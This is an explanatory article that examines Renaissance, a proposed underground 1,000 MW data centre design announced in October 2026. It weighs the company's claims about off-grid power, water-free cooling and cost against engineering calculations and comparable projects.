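# Renaissance: a proposed underground data centre design of October 2026

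## What Renaissance announced in October 2026

Renaissance is a design for large underground data centres that would run without grid electricity or municipal water. The Renaissance System, a company founded in 2026, launched it on 26 October of that year. The company says one campus could hold up to 1,000 megawatts (MW) of computing on 30 acres. It hopes to sign its first commercial agreements in Virginia in early 2027.

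Nearly everything public about the design comes from one article on the trade site DataCenterNews, by Salivio (2026), in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*. Web and news searches turn up no press release, no company website and no second report of the launch. Salivio relays the company's claims as claims, and notes that its performance figures are design targets: numbers the designers aim for, which nobody has measured on a built system. (Starwood's Renaissance Tech Park in Fairfax County, Virginia, is a different project.)

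According to Salivio, The Renaissance System would license the design as intellectual property, provide professional engineering oversight, and work with a separate design and construction partner at each site. The campus would be built in modules, repeated units that a builder can add one after another. Someone else would presumably buy the land, raise the money, excavate the site and run the data centre. This keeps costs low for a young company entering an expensive business, but it leaves much of the risk with the licensee, who will own the excavation whether or not the cooling performs as promised. A contract could shift some of that risk back through guarantees, but Salivio reports no fee, warranty or other terms.

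"Professional engineering oversight" has a fairly definite meaning in the United States, where a professional engineer, or P.E., holds a state licence to practise. *Blackwell Grp LLC's CEO Cites Hem Rana's Professional Engineering License*, a company release in Informed Infrastructure, quotes the requirements from the National Society of Professional Engineers: a four-year degree, at least four years of work under a licensed engineer, two exams and a licence from the state's board. The oversight would therefore put a qualified person's name on the drawings, but a licence doesn't guarantee that a new kind of building will meet its targets.

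### What a data centre contains

A data centre is a building or campus full of computers that do work for people elsewhere. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government (Scott, 2026), describes its parts. Rows of racks hold central processing units for general tasks and graphics processing units (GPUs) for the heavy arithmetic of generative AI. Fibre-optic cables and switches carry data in and out. Uninterruptible power supplies and backup generators keep the machines running through an outage, and a cooling system keeps them from overheating.

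Cooling matters so much because processors turn practically all the power they draw into heat. USC's *The Data Center Next Door* (2026), a guide for communities facing such projects, compares the cooling system to a car engine's, in that a fluid picks up heat at the chip, releases it to the outside air and returns. A hall with 1,000 MW of computers therefore produces about 1,000 MW of heat, whether it is above or below ground.

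The site's water use depends on how the fluid releases its heat. In the open-loop system that USC describes, a cooling tower sprays hot water into the air, where part of it evaporates and cools the rest, which consumes a great deal of water. A closed loop loses no fluid to evaporation, but refrigerating the fluid takes a lot of electricity. Operators often have to use more of one resource to save the other, and Renaissance would have neither a water main nor a grid connection as a backup.

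The heat has also become more concentrated. According to USC, chilled air was enough when a rack drew up to about 8 kilowatts (kW), but not when AI pushed racks to between 15 and 40 kW from about 2021. The newest racks draw from about 120 kW to several hundred kilowatts, according to *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance from ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling. A supply of 1,000 MW would feed 25,000 racks at 40 kW each, but only about 8,300 at 120 kW. Denser racks therefore need less floor space, which matters on a small site, but they give off the same total heat.

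The IT load is the power that the computers draw. Pumps, fans, chillers, lighting and electrical losses add overhead, which is usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by its IT load. A site that takes in 10 MW and delivers 8 MW to its servers has a PUE of 1.25. The Renaissance System has given no PUE for its design. If the PUE were 1.15, a full campus would need 1,150 MW, made up of 1,000 MW of IT load and 150 MW of overhead.

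The ratio also varies through the year. Engineers use its peak to size the power system and its average to estimate annual energy use. Operators of ordinary data centres make the same distinction when they order a utility connection, but a campus that generates all its own electricity has no utility to cover a shortfall on the hottest afternoon.

Scott equates the electricity use of a 100 MW data centre, roughly 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, with that of about 81,000 American homes. At full size and full use, Renaissance would use ten times as much, 8.76 terawatt-hours a year or the equivalent of about 810,000 homes, before any overhead.

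The company's financial claim uses the term total cost of ownership (TCO), which means the cost of building, equipping, running and maintaining a facility over a stated period. In USC's breakdown of the cost of developing a 100 MW site, IT equipment accounts for 65%, mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems for 20%, the core and shell of the building for 10%, and land and site work for 5%. Those shares cover only the first build. GPUs last three to six years, so an owner who keeps a site full for 30 years buys between five and ten generations of them. Any 30-year total depends heavily on whether it includes those purchases.

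### The claims

The table sets out what Salivio reports the company as claiming.

| Subject | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 1,000 MW of IT load within 30 acres (about 121,400 square metres) | Design target |
| Power | No electricity from the grid | Design target |
| Water | No municipal water | Design target |
| Pollution | No air or water pollution; no stormwater ponds to hold contaminants | Design target, not verified in the field |
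| Neighbours | Fewer visible structures and less noise | Design target, no figure given |
| Resilience | Less exposure to severe weather, supply-chain disruption and attacks on infrastructure | Design target, no figure given |
| Drones | Protection against drone attack | Design target, no figure given |
| Electromagnetic pulse | "Level 3" protection, exceeding military standards by a factor of three to ten | Design target |
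| Cost | TCO more than $100 billion lower over 30 years, based on the Virginia market; more further west | Company estimate |
| Locations | Mapped for Virginia, West Virginia, Tennessee, New Mexico and Texas | Company statement |

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of electromagnetic energy that can damage electronics and power lines. A high-altitude nuclear explosion is one possible source.

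Several of these claims are matters of degree and would be easy to meet in part. Almost any buried building, for example, is less visible than one on the surface. The size claim is more specific because it commits the company to both a power capacity and a land area. In July 2026, the developers Crusoe and Lancium announced a conventional campus of the same power for Childress, Texas. StorageNewsletter's *Crusoe and Lancium Announce 1.0 Gigawatt AI Data Center Campus in Childress* (2026) gives its area as 270 acres. That is nine times the land Renaissance plans to use. The comparison is loose, since the Childress campus lists solar power among its features and a developer in rural Texas has little reason to save land, but it gives an idea of how far the target is from what others are building.

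The saving is the hardest claim to interpret. Salivio does not report the size of the campus or the kind of conventional facility the company compared it with. If the saving is for a single 1,000 MW campus, it averages about $3.3 billion a year, or $100 million per megawatt of IT load over the whole period. If "based on the Virginia market" means savings across many sites in the state, the saving per site could be far smaller. The first reading seems more natural, given the remark that savings are larger further west, but the wording allows either.

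"Mapped" is also vague. It could mean that the company has chosen parcels of land, or only that it has looked at geology and climate across whole states. The five states have little in common as data centre markets. According to Scott, Virginia had 570 data centres in February 2026, the most of any state, and Texas was second with 407. Tennessee had 61, New Mexico 21 and West Virginia 8. A design that does without local power and water might appeal most where those are scarce, which could explain the choice of New Mexico, but the published account doesn't include the company's reasons for choosing these five states.

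### The company's case against the alternatives

The Renaissance System presents its design as an answer to "megaboxes", its name for the very large windowless halls that now house most new computing. It argues that these buildings cost more and become harder to permit as sites grow. The claim about permits fits Salivio's account of American developers facing rising scrutiny over electricity, water, land and the effect of industrial buildings on neighbours. The claim about cost needs figures, and the company has not supplied any. Large projects often get cheaper per unit as they grow, so the company would have to show a specific reason why data centres do the opposite, such as the price of a grid connection or of years of delay.

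The aesthetic complaint is easier to check. *What's It Like Inside a Data Center?* (Marx, 2026) describes a suburb in Ashburn, Virginia, where the white walls of a large facility show above a thick screen of trees and high-voltage transmission lines tower overhead. Putting such a building underground would hide more of it than trees do. If the site really generated its own power, it would not need the transmission lines either, but the generating equipment would still have to go somewhere.

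The company also objects to fuel cells, which it says leave communities with long-term gas infrastructure, and dismisses computing in space. It argues that maintenance in space is so constrained that an operator must send up more IT equipment than the work requires. Because failed servers in orbit are hard to replace, the operator has to launch spares and pay for machines that may never be used. This is a fair criticism of orbital computing, but few developers choosing a site in Virginia are considering orbit, so it does little to recommend Renaissance over its actual competition, a conventional building a few miles away. Access is also a concern underground. GPUs last three to six years, so crews would have to carry out the entire stock of computers and bring in a new one several times over the life of the campus.

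### Channing Blackwell

Channing Blackwell, P.E., speaks for the project. Salivio quotes him at length without giving his title. Blackwell says he began working with his father, the engineer William Blackwell, on heavy construction sites around Washington, D.C., in the 1970s, at age twelve. He mentions the Metro tunnels, deep shoring (temporary structures that hold back the sides of an excavation) and the Vietnam Memorial. He claims more than 50 years of engineering experience, which must include his childhood work.

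He appears to be the Channing Blackwell who owns Blackwell Grp, an engineering firm in Gainesville, Virginia. Salivio does not name the firm, so this identification is based on his name, profession and location. Gainesville is a short drive from Haymarket, where the family's other story takes place. In the release carried by Informed Infrastructure, the firm lists the John F. Kennedy Eternal Flame, the National World War II Memorial and the National Museum of African American History and Culture among its past projects. The Eternal Flame dates from the 1960s, so the list includes work from before Channing Blackwell's own career, and the release does not specify what the firm did on each project. A smaller piece of evidence is that Montgomery County, Maryland's *Residential Special Inspectors* lists a William Channing Blackwell of the same firm. The register covers engineers who may certify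 inspections of footings (the bases of foundations) and parging (the mortar coating on foundation walls) at residential sites.

All this suggests that Blackwell is a working civil and structural engineer with long experience of excavation and construction around Washington. That experience is relevant to the excavation, but less so to generating as much power as a large power station, cooling a gigawatt of chips or electromagnetic shielding. The projects named in the release include no data centres. Blackwell refers to "our engineering team", which may well include people who know those fields, but the announcement as reported identifies none of them. He also puts the work at twelve months. A capable team could produce a concept and a good set of calculations in that time, but finished construction drawings for a new type of 1,000 MW campus would be surprising.

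Blackwell gives his mother, Patricia Keel Blackwell, equal credit as an influence. He says she played a major part in running the local campaign against Disney's plans for Haymarket, and that she lobbied Congress to stop them. That fight began in November 1993, when the Walt Disney Company announced an American history theme park there. The National Park Service places the planned 3,000-acre development 3.5 miles from the Manassas battlefield park, a Civil War site. The plan also included up to 4,500 housing units and more than two million square feet of commercial space, according to *When Mickey Came to Town*, a history by the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that helped lead the opposition.

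Independent evidence supports at least part of the family's account. The Christian Science Monitor's *Disney Seeks New Site for History Park* (1994), published days after Disney gave up the site, quotes a Pat Blackwell, board member of a largely local citizens' group named Protect. She said of Disney's chairman that it "just took him a long time to pack his bags." She was evidently prominent enough for a national newspaper to seek her out, but it is harder to tell how central she was. The Piedmont Environmental Council does not mention her in its history, but it has its own role to describe, and many people worked on the campaign.

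The episode helps to explain how Blackwell pitches Renaissance. According to the Piedmont Environmental Council, a poll taken a week after Disney's announcement found 75% support among those who knew of the company, and within months another poll found 75% of people opposed. Opponents worried about sprawl, traffic and damage to historic land. Somebody who grew up around that fight would know how quickly a popular project can lose local support. The selling points of Renaissance (little to see or hear, no draw on local power or water) address the objections residents now raise against data centres. Blackwell calls it a "purple" design, fit for both Republican and Democratic states, and talks about jobs and local revenue. The company also plans a rating system to help communities and regulators judge deployments.

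### What the company has not disclosed

The largest gap is the source of the electricity. The company objects to fuel cells, which narrows the choice a little, but it has not named a generator, a fuel or a storage system in any published statement. Nor has it described how it would cool the computers, where the heat would leave the site, or what would replace municipal water if the cooling needs any. ASHRAE argues that designers of AI data centres can no longer treat power and cooling separately, since a decision about one directly affects the other. An outside engineer who knows neither the power source nor the cooling method cannot check the PUE, and so cannot work out how large the power plant has to be.

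The structure is described just as vaguely, with no stated depth, number of levels, thickness of cover or module size. It is unclear whether the 30 acres include the generating equipment and whatever has to stand on the surface. For the EMP claim, Salivio reports neither the standard behind "level 3" nor the quantity that is supposed to be three to ten times better.

The company has published no cost model or construction price, and has named no investors, customers, landowners or construction partners. Salivio reports that the first agreements remain subject to investor negotiations and permitting. It is also unclear whether the intellectual property consists of patents, copyright in the drawings, trade secrets or some mixture. A company that earns its money from licensing has reason to keep its methods private until a licensee signs, which would explain silence about a novel structural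 detail or heat exchanger. It is a weaker reason for withholding the type of fuel, which regulators and neighbours would have to learn before anyone could build.

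## Power without a grid connection

At the assumed PUE of 1.15, a full Renaissance campus would need 1,150 MW continuously, or 10.07 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year.

The Renaissance System has not named the source of this power, but its statements narrow the possibilities. It says the design takes no electricity from the grid and causes no air pollution, and it objects to fuel cells because they leave communities with long-term gas infrastructure. According to Salivio, the company also says the campus would not need the ponds that hold "contaminants from fossil fuel and industrial activity", which suggests that it would keep no fossil fuel on site, not even diesel for backup.

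Plans to generate power on site are now fairly common. Vincent (2026), in *Power First*, reports from an industry summit that on-site generation is moving from backup to permanent supply. According to *Introducing POWERLESS*, a summary of student research from the UCLA Institute of the Environment and Sustainability, the board of PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, recommended faster connections for data centres that bring their own generation and penalties for those that don't. Renaissance would go further and have no grid connection at all.

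### Spare capacity and batteries

A grid pools hundreds of power stations. When one fails, the others raise their output slightly and customers rarely notice. A data centre with a utility connection still keeps backup generators, but these run for only a few hours a year, so they can be cheap and inefficient. On an isolated site, the main generators run all the time and need regular overhauls, and the owner has to buy every spare.

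The number of spare generators needed depends on the size of each unit. If outages are independent and each generator is out of service 5% of the time for breakdowns and maintenance, the binomial distribution gives the time in an average year when the working units cannot supply 1,150 MW. The 5% is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a well-kept gas plant.

| Unit size | Units needed | Units installed | Installed capacity | Time short of power per year |
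|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 23 | 23 | 1,150 MW | about 6,070 hours |
| 50 MW | 23 | 25 | 1,250 MW | about 1,110 hours |
| 50 MW | 23 | 30 | 1,500 MW | about 45 minutes |
| 400 MW | 3 | 5 | 2,000 MW | about 10 hours |
| 400 MW | 3 | 6 | 2,400 MW | about 45 minutes |

With 25 machines, two of them spares, three or more will be out about 13% of the time, leaving the plant short of power. Bringing the shortfall under an hour takes 30 of the 50 MW units, or 30% more capacity than the load. With 400 MW units, the owner needs capacity of more than double the load for the same result, because each spare is so large. A shortfall need not cause a blackout. If one 50 MW unit too many were out, the operator would have to shed about 4% of the load, and some AI work can be postponed.

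The calculation is optimistic in assuming that outages are independent. A frozen pipeline or a fault in the main switchgear could stop all 30 generators at once. A grid connection protects against this kind of failure. Without one, the owner would need a second fuel supply, fuel stored on site, or very large batteries.

The campus needs batteries anyway, because AI training draws power unevenly. Thousands of GPUs work on one model in step and then pause together to exchange results, so the load of a whole hall can drop and recover within seconds. On a large grid, the combined momentum of the spinning generators softens these swings. On an isolated site, the swings could push the supply frequency far enough from normal to trip the generators. Batteries respond within a fraction of a second and can absorb the swings while the generators hold steady.

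This smoothing requires a lot of power but little energy. A 300 MW swing lasting ten seconds involves only about 0.8 megawatt-hours (MWh). Powering the whole campus for 15 minutes while spare generators start would take about 290 MWh, which is large but well within what developers now build. Slides by Tabak (2026) for the data centre developer Verrus describe batteries that replace diesel generators and act as a "shock absorber" for the grid. Renaissance could use such batteries to protect its own small network.

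### Gas turbines and engines

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins a shaft. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, and turns about half of the fuel's energy into electricity. Simple-cycle turbines, which lack the steam stage, and reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines, start faster and are easier to buy in small units. However, they waste more fuel. A simple-cycle turbine turns perhaps 36% of the fuel's energy into electricity, and a good engine somewhat more.

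Generating 10.07 TWh of electricity at 50% efficiency requires 20.1 TWh of heat. A cubic foot of natural gas holds about 0.3 kilowatt-hours, so the campus would burn about 66 billion cubic feet a year (1.9 billion cubic metres). Gas releases about 0.18 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat, so the campus would emit 3.6 million tonnes a year. At 36% efficiency, the totals rise to 92 billion cubic feet and 5.1 million tonnes. Over the 30 years covered by the company's cost estimate, an all-gas campus would emit between 110 and 150 million tonnes.

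Gas plants also emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Catalysts remove most of them, but a combined-cycle plant that met a strict limit of two parts per million would still release around 230 tonnes a year at this output. Carbon capture could cut the carbon dioxide emissions, but it would require more land and power, and the plant would still need a gas supply.

The gas would have to come by pipeline, because even the efficient plant would use about 180 million cubic feet a day. Delivering that much as liquefied gas would take roughly 220 road tankers a day, or one every six or seven minutes. The plant would normally occupy tens of acres, so it would take space from the data halls on a 30-acre site unless the developer built it elsewhere.

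GE Vernova, one of the main gas turbine manufacturers, has sold out of its largest, heavy-duty turbines through 2028, so a licensee who signed with Renaissance in early 2027 might wait until 2029 or later. Smaller units offer a way to avoid this wait. Proctor (2026), in *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus*, reports an agreement in December 2026 to deliver and install enough generators for a campus a little under half the size of Renaissance.

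Gas is therefore the most practical way to run a gigawatt campus without the grid in the next few years, but the company's statements exclude it more clearly than any other source.

### Fuel cells and the gas they need

A fuel cell makes electricity by reacting hydrogen with oxygen across a thin layer called an electrolyte. Nothing burns, so it gives off very little nitrogen oxide. The types sold for data centres can extract the hydrogen from natural gas themselves, but the carbon in the gas still becomes carbon dioxide. Supplying 1,150 MW at 50% to 55% efficiency would release 3.3 to 3.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, barely less than a good combined-cycle plant would.

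Fuel cells come as factory-built units of a few hundred kilowatts, so one failure removes little capacity, and installers can stack them to save land. Bloom Energy, a leading supplier, planned to reach two gigawatts of yearly production by the end of 2026. A full campus would need more than half a year of that output.

The Renaissance System's objection to the pipeline that gas-fed fuel cells would need is sound. A campus running on them would use about 60 billion cubic feet of gas a year or more, and whoever built the pipeline would expect decades of payments. But the same objection applies to turbines and engines, which need at least as much gas. If the company holds to it, it has ruled out every gas-fired source, including the quickest to build.

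The word "long-term" may be open to dispute. Data Center Frontier's *Onsite Energy Plans for New Data Center Projects Reflect Industry's Decarbonization Investment* (2023) reports that Amazon planned gas fuel cells for several Oregon data centres and described them as a stopgap until it could buy more wind and solar power. An isolated campus cannot switch to renewable power delivered over the grid.

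The campus could switch to hydrogen fuel cells, which emit only water. At 50% efficiency it would need about 600,000 tonnes of hydrogen a year, or 1,650 tonnes a day. Data Center Frontier describes a 2023 plan by the company Fidelis New Energy to make hydrogen in Mason County, West Virginia, in four phases. Each phase would produce more than 500 tonnes a day at a capital cost of about $2 billion, and Renaissance would use the output of more than three of them. Fidelis intended to make much of its hydrogen from natural gas and store the carbon dioxide underground, so hydrogen made this way would still require gas infrastructure. Making the hydrogen from water would avoid that but use around 30 TWh of electricity a year, three times what the campus consumes.

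### Small nuclear reactors

Small modular reactors split uranium to make heat, which drives a steam turbine in most designs. Each reactor produces up to about 300 MW, and the makers hope to save money by building them in factories. The reactors emit no carbon dioxide or nitrogen oxides in operation and run for a long time on one load of fuel, so they would fit all three of the company's statements.

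Nobody can deliver small reactors soon. None is yet in commercial service in the United States, according to Castilho (2026) in *Trying to Get Away From Gas Turbines, Data Centers Place Their Hopes*. One of the more prominent projects is Cascade, in Washington State, where the utility group Energy Northwest could build up to 12 reactors totalling 960 MW. Amazon has a right to buy power from the first 320 MW. Yet the federal regulator had received no permit application for the plant by 30 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026). Renaissance would need 15 reactors of this type to reach 1,150 MW, before any spares.

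Virginia is keen on small nuclear reactors. Virginia Business' *Virginia eyes nuclear to power booming data centers* (2025) reports that the utility Dominion is exploring one at its North Anna nuclear plant, and that experts warn of cost overruns and delays. Busse's *Developer reveals proposed location for Amherst County nuclear energy project* (2026) reports that the developer Geenex Power announced another nuclear project in the state in October 2026. Both are proposals, and a licensee who wanted reactors would need another source of power for the years before they arrived.

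*Blue Energy, GE Vernova Advance 'Gas Bridge' Model to Unlock Nuclear Finance* (Patel, 2026) describes a scheme to power AI data centres with natural gas and small nuclear reactors, which also lowers the risk for those who finance the reactors. Using this approach at Renaissance would mean air pollution and a gas connection, at least for a while.

### Solar panels and batteries

Solar panels would have to generate 1,150 MW on average. At a capacity factor of 25%, meaning that their average output over the year is a quarter of their maximum, that would take 4,600 MW of panels. Solar farms commonly occupy five to ten acres per megawatt, so the panels would need 23,000 to 46,000 acres, or 36 to 72 square miles. The campus's own 30 acres would hold about 6 MW of panels at best, with an average output of 1.5 MW, a little over a thousandth of what the site needs.

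A capacity factor of 25% may also be too high for Virginia. Land Art Generator's *How to Power a 2.2 GW A.I. Data Center* uses 18.5%, and at that rate Renaissance would need 6,200 MW of panels and 31,000 to 62,000 acres. Both totals are based on average output over the year, but panels produce much less in winter. A developer would have to install more panels, add another power source or store energy for months.

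Running the campus through a single 14-hour night at 1,150 MW would take about 16 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of storage. Google announced its Steel River project in Arkansas in *Our largest solar and battery storage project ever* (Conkling and Scott, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *Google inks deal for massive Arkansas solar and storage project*, reports that it will have 2.5 GW of generation and 2.9 GWh of batteries, with completion due in 2029. An isolated Renaissance campus would need nearly twice that generation and more than five times that storage. Steel River needs less because it feeds the regional grid, which has other sources of power after dark.

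Wind helps because it often blows at night. Land Art Generator's mix for a constant 2.2 GW load is 6.5 GW of solar, 5 GW of wind and 10 GWh of batteries. The same mix for a 1,150 MW load would be 3.4 GW of solar, 2.6 GW of wind and 5.2 GWh of batteries. The batteries would last only four and a half hours at full load, which is enough for the evening and short lulls but not for a calm, cloudy week.

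Longer storage is coming. POWER Magazine's *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center* (2026) mentions a deal in Minnesota that includes a 30 GWh iron-air battery from Form Energy, which delivers up to 300 MW. Four of these could power the campus for about 100 hours, enough to get through most bad weather, but they would not reduce the land needed.

### Deep geothermal

A geothermal plant uses heat from deep rock to drive a turbine. Where the rock is hot but has few natural cracks, engineers can fracture it, pump water down one well and recover it hot from another, a method called enhanced geothermal. Such a plant runs day and night and emits almost nothing if the fluid stays in a closed loop. It might also appeal to a company that already plans to build underground.

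The difficulty is that rock replaces its heat slowly. At moderate temperatures, a plant might plausibly turn 13% of the heat into electricity, so it would need almost 9,000 MW of heat to generate 1,150 MW of power. Supplying that for 30 years would mean cooling about 73 cubic kilometres of rock by 50°C. If the hot layer were a kilometre thick, it would have to extend under about 18,000 acres. Hotter rock that could cool by 100°C would halve the area, but it would still be 300 times the size of the campus. Most of that land could remain farms or forest, since the wells take up little of the surface, but the developer would need rights to the heat beneath it.

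Rock in Virginia is generally cooler at a given depth than in the western states, so geothermal wells would have to go deeper and cost more. Of the five states for which the company has mapped Renaissance, New Mexico looks more promising. POWER Magazine reports that Google has arranged 115 MW of enhanced geothermal power from Fervo Energy in Nevada, under a tariff that state regulators approved in May 2025. A full Renaissance campus would need ten times as much, but a first module with 100 MW of IT load would need the same 115 MW. A western licensee might therefore start with one geothermal-powered module, though it would still need spare wells and turbines.

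### What fits the company's statements

| Source | No air pollution | No long-term gas infrastructure | Within 30 acres | Available at 1,150 MW by about 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines or engines | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Fuel cells on natural gas | Little except carbon dioxide | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Fuel cells on hydrogen | Yes, on campus | Depends on how the hydrogen is made | Cells possibly, hydrogen plant no | Unlikely |
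| Small reactors | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Solar with batteries | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Deep geothermal | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |

All six technologies could work without a grid connection. Reactors, solar and geothermal also meet the other two statements, as does hydrogen if it is made without natural gas. But none of these seems able to supply a full campus from within 30 acres by 2030. The company could solve part of this problem by counting only smog-forming gases, not carbon dioxide, as air pollution. Gas-fed fuel cells would then fit best, although they are the only technology the company has singled out for criticism.

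The published claims are easier to reconcile if the power station is somewhere else, since the 30 acres may cover only the data halls. Power from a solar farm or a reactor ten miles away, delivered by a private line, would not be grid electricity in the usual sense, and a hydrogen pipeline would not be a gas main. The claims could therefore all be literally true even if the campus depended on a great deal of land outside the site.

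The claims could be true on this reading, but the case for the design would be weaker. A solar supply would cover at least 770 times the area of the campus, so building a 30-acre data centre instead of a 270-acre one would barely change total land use. Neighbours would also have to live with the private transmission line. The company could settle the matter by publishing a site plan that shows the generators.

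### Projects that generate their own power

The closest large comparison is the Meitner Energy Center in the Texas Panhandle. Intersect (2026), a developer that Google bought in March 2026, announced the centre's construction on 4 June. The site pairs a Google data centre with more than a gigawatt of wind, solar and battery storage. Clean sources are to supply most of its power from the first day, and on-site gas will meet a minority of the demand. Particle's *Google Breaks Ground on Meitner Energy Center in Texas Panhandle* gives the battery capacity as roughly 3 GWh.

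Google chose to include gas at Meitner even though it has some of the world's best energy buyers and the site has cheap land and strong winds. Meitner also probably needs less steady power than Renaissance would. A gigawatt of wind and solar yields perhaps 250 to 360 MW on average, so if this covers more than half of the demand, the data centre uses less than about 700 MW. This is an estimate because, according to POWER Magazine, Google has not disclosed the computing load, peak demand or opening date. Intersect says the dedicated power will "help meet" demand, so the site may also have a grid connection.

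An earlier pair of projects in Haskell County, Texas, shows that a power plant can be ready before the data centre beside it. Intersect expected its 640 MW of solar and 1.3 GWh of batteries to start operating in June 2026, when Google had only recently begun building the data centre.

Google's Goodnight campus, near Amarillo, is about the same size as Renaissance, with about 1 GW of IT capacity. Trinetti (2026), in *Google’s Goodnight Data Centers*, reports that the campus has approval to draw 525 MW from the grid and that a proposed 933 MW gas plant could supply much of the rest. Together they would supply 1,458 MW, close to the 1,500 MW in the redundancy example above. As of September 2026, the gas plant had unresolved problems with permits and water.

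A few developers promise complete independence from the grid. Data City, near Laredo in Texas, would be "fully islanded" from the state's grid, according to H2Tech's *Energy Abundance announces behind the meter data center hub* (2025). It would use wind, solar, batteries and gas turbines that gradually switch to hydrogen from salt caverns holding 2 TWh. At 50% efficiency, that store could run Renaissance for about 36 days, which is the kind of reserve an isolated renewable site needs. DC Byte's *Data City* lists 50,000 acres for 5 GW, or ten acres per megawatt, compared with 0.03 for Renaissance. The first 300 MW were due in 2026, but DC Byte still lists them as planned.

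Other campuses are larger still. *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* (Patel, 2026) describes a campus in Kentucky with 4.6 GW of dedicated generation. In West Virginia, the computing company Nscale took over a Mason County site that Fidelis had planned around hydrogen. Nscale's March 2026 announcement, carried by AAP, describes up to 2,250 acres and a private power network that could grow past 8 GW. In Virginia, the developer Balico proposed a data centre campus with a 3,500 MW gas plant on more than 2,200 acres in Pittsylvania County. Marcellus Drilling News' *Plan for Va. Data Center with 3,500 MW Gas-Fired Plant Canceled* reports that Balico reduced the plant to 300 MW after local resistance, and that the project has since been cancelled.

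The Virginia project most like Renaissance in spirit is the Surry Green Energy Center, which the developer Green Energy Partners proposed in 2023 for 641 acres beside an existing nuclear power station. Turbomachinery Magazine's *Virginia to Host Integrated Green Energy Center* describes 1 GW of data centres, a hydrogen plant and four to six small reactors of about 250 MW each. Six reactors would produce 1,500 MW. With one shut for refuelling, the remaining 1,250 MW would cover a load of 1,150 MW, but if a second reactor failed at the same time, the site would be 150 MW short. The developer planned to use hydrogen for backup power.

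The developers planned to run the first data centres on grid power and use the revenue to pay for the reactors, which they expected within 10 to 12 years, according to The Smithfield Times' *Surry proposes ‘emerging technologies’ zoning*. Data Center Frontier quotes Michael Hewitt, who heads their partner IP3, as saying that if the nuclear part failed, "we still have a data center site that makes money".

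The Smithfield Times' *Surry approves nuclear-powered data center campus that promises more than 1,300 jobs* (2024) reports that Surry County's supervisors approved the rezoning by three votes to two in February 2024, and that completion was expected by 2036. The reactors still needed a separate permit. In February 2026 the supervisors scheduled a hearing on changes to the zoning district's rules, according to Surry County's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026). By November, Baxtel's tracker page *Green Energy Center* marked the project "In Doubt", a label it uses for developments facing regulatory or community opposition. Surry had 21 times the land of Renaissance, a nuclear station next door and permission in principle to rely on the grid for its first decade, none of which a Renaissance licensee in Virginia would have.

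## Removing the heat without municipal water

A full Renaissance campus would have to remove heat at about the same rate as it used electricity, because its processors, pumps, fans and cables would turn practically all of their power into heat. *Project Phase 1 Report* (2026), a study by the National Laboratory of the Rockies and several partners, therefore treats 1,000 MW of computing and auxiliary load as 1,000 MW of heat. On the same basis, Renaissance would produce 1,150 MW of heat, day and night.

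The company's promise covers only municipal water, so it would allow cooling with water from wells, rivers or rain, or with no water at all.

### From the chip to the outside

NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes how heat leaves the company's latest AI servers. Liquid flows through cold plates, which are hollow metal blocks pressed against the processors. The liquid, three parts water to one part antifreeze, enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. It then passes through a heat exchanger called a coolant distribution unit, where it warms a second loop of water without mixing with it. The second loop carries the heat out of the building to dry coolers, where fans blow outside air across finned pipes.

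Heat flows only from warmer to cooler things, so each step needs a drop in temperature. *Grid Impact of Reservoir Thermal Energy Storage for Data Center Cooling* (Halloran, Luo and colleagues, 2026) models a data centre in northern Virginia with 1,000 MW of heat to remove. Its servers take in coolant at 40°C, which requires water at 35°C in the second loop. A dry cooler can bring that water to within 5°C of the outside air, so it can provide all the cooling until the air reaches 30°C. On hotter days a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, must provide extra cooling. If the servers accepted coolant at 45°C, as NVIDIA's do, the dry cooler would be enough until the air reached 35°C, and a site in Virginia would seldom need its chillers.

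A closed loop like this saves water, but the heat still has to end up in the ground, the air or some other body of water. With a 10°C rise, the second loop at Renaissance would have to circulate about 27 cubic metres of water a second, as much as a small river. If the loop held 10,000 cubic metres and the dry coolers stopped, the water would warm by a degree every 36 seconds and approach boiling point in about half an hour.

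### The ground

The rock around an underground building seems the obvious place to put its heat, because the rock is cool all year and using it would require nothing on the surface.

The ground beneath the 30 acres, to a depth of 100 m, has a volume of 12.1 million cubic metres. A cubic metre of ordinary soil and rock absorbs about 2.2 megajoules (MJ) for each degree it warms. Heating the block by one degree would take 26.7 million MJ, which the campus would produce in about six and a half hours. Winick, Kitz and Adams (2025), in *Reducing Data Center Peak Cooling Demand and Energy Costs*, use 2.65 MJ for solid rock, and their figures give almost 3 MJ for rock with water in a fifth of its volume. With those values, the one-degree rise would take between eight and nine hours.

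Starting from 16°C, the block would reach 45°C, the temperature of the water it had to cool, in eight to eleven days, after which it would be useless for cooling. Groundwater in eastern Virginia is mostly in the middle to upper teens Celsius, according to the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's *Groundwater Supply East of Interstate 95* (2026).

Some heat would leak into the surrounding rock and up to the surface, but far too slowly to cool the data centre. Each square metre of the site would have to shed 9.5 kW, about nine times the strength of midday sunlight. Rock conducts heat so poorly that moving this much through a layer one metre thick would take a temperature difference of nearly 4,000°C.

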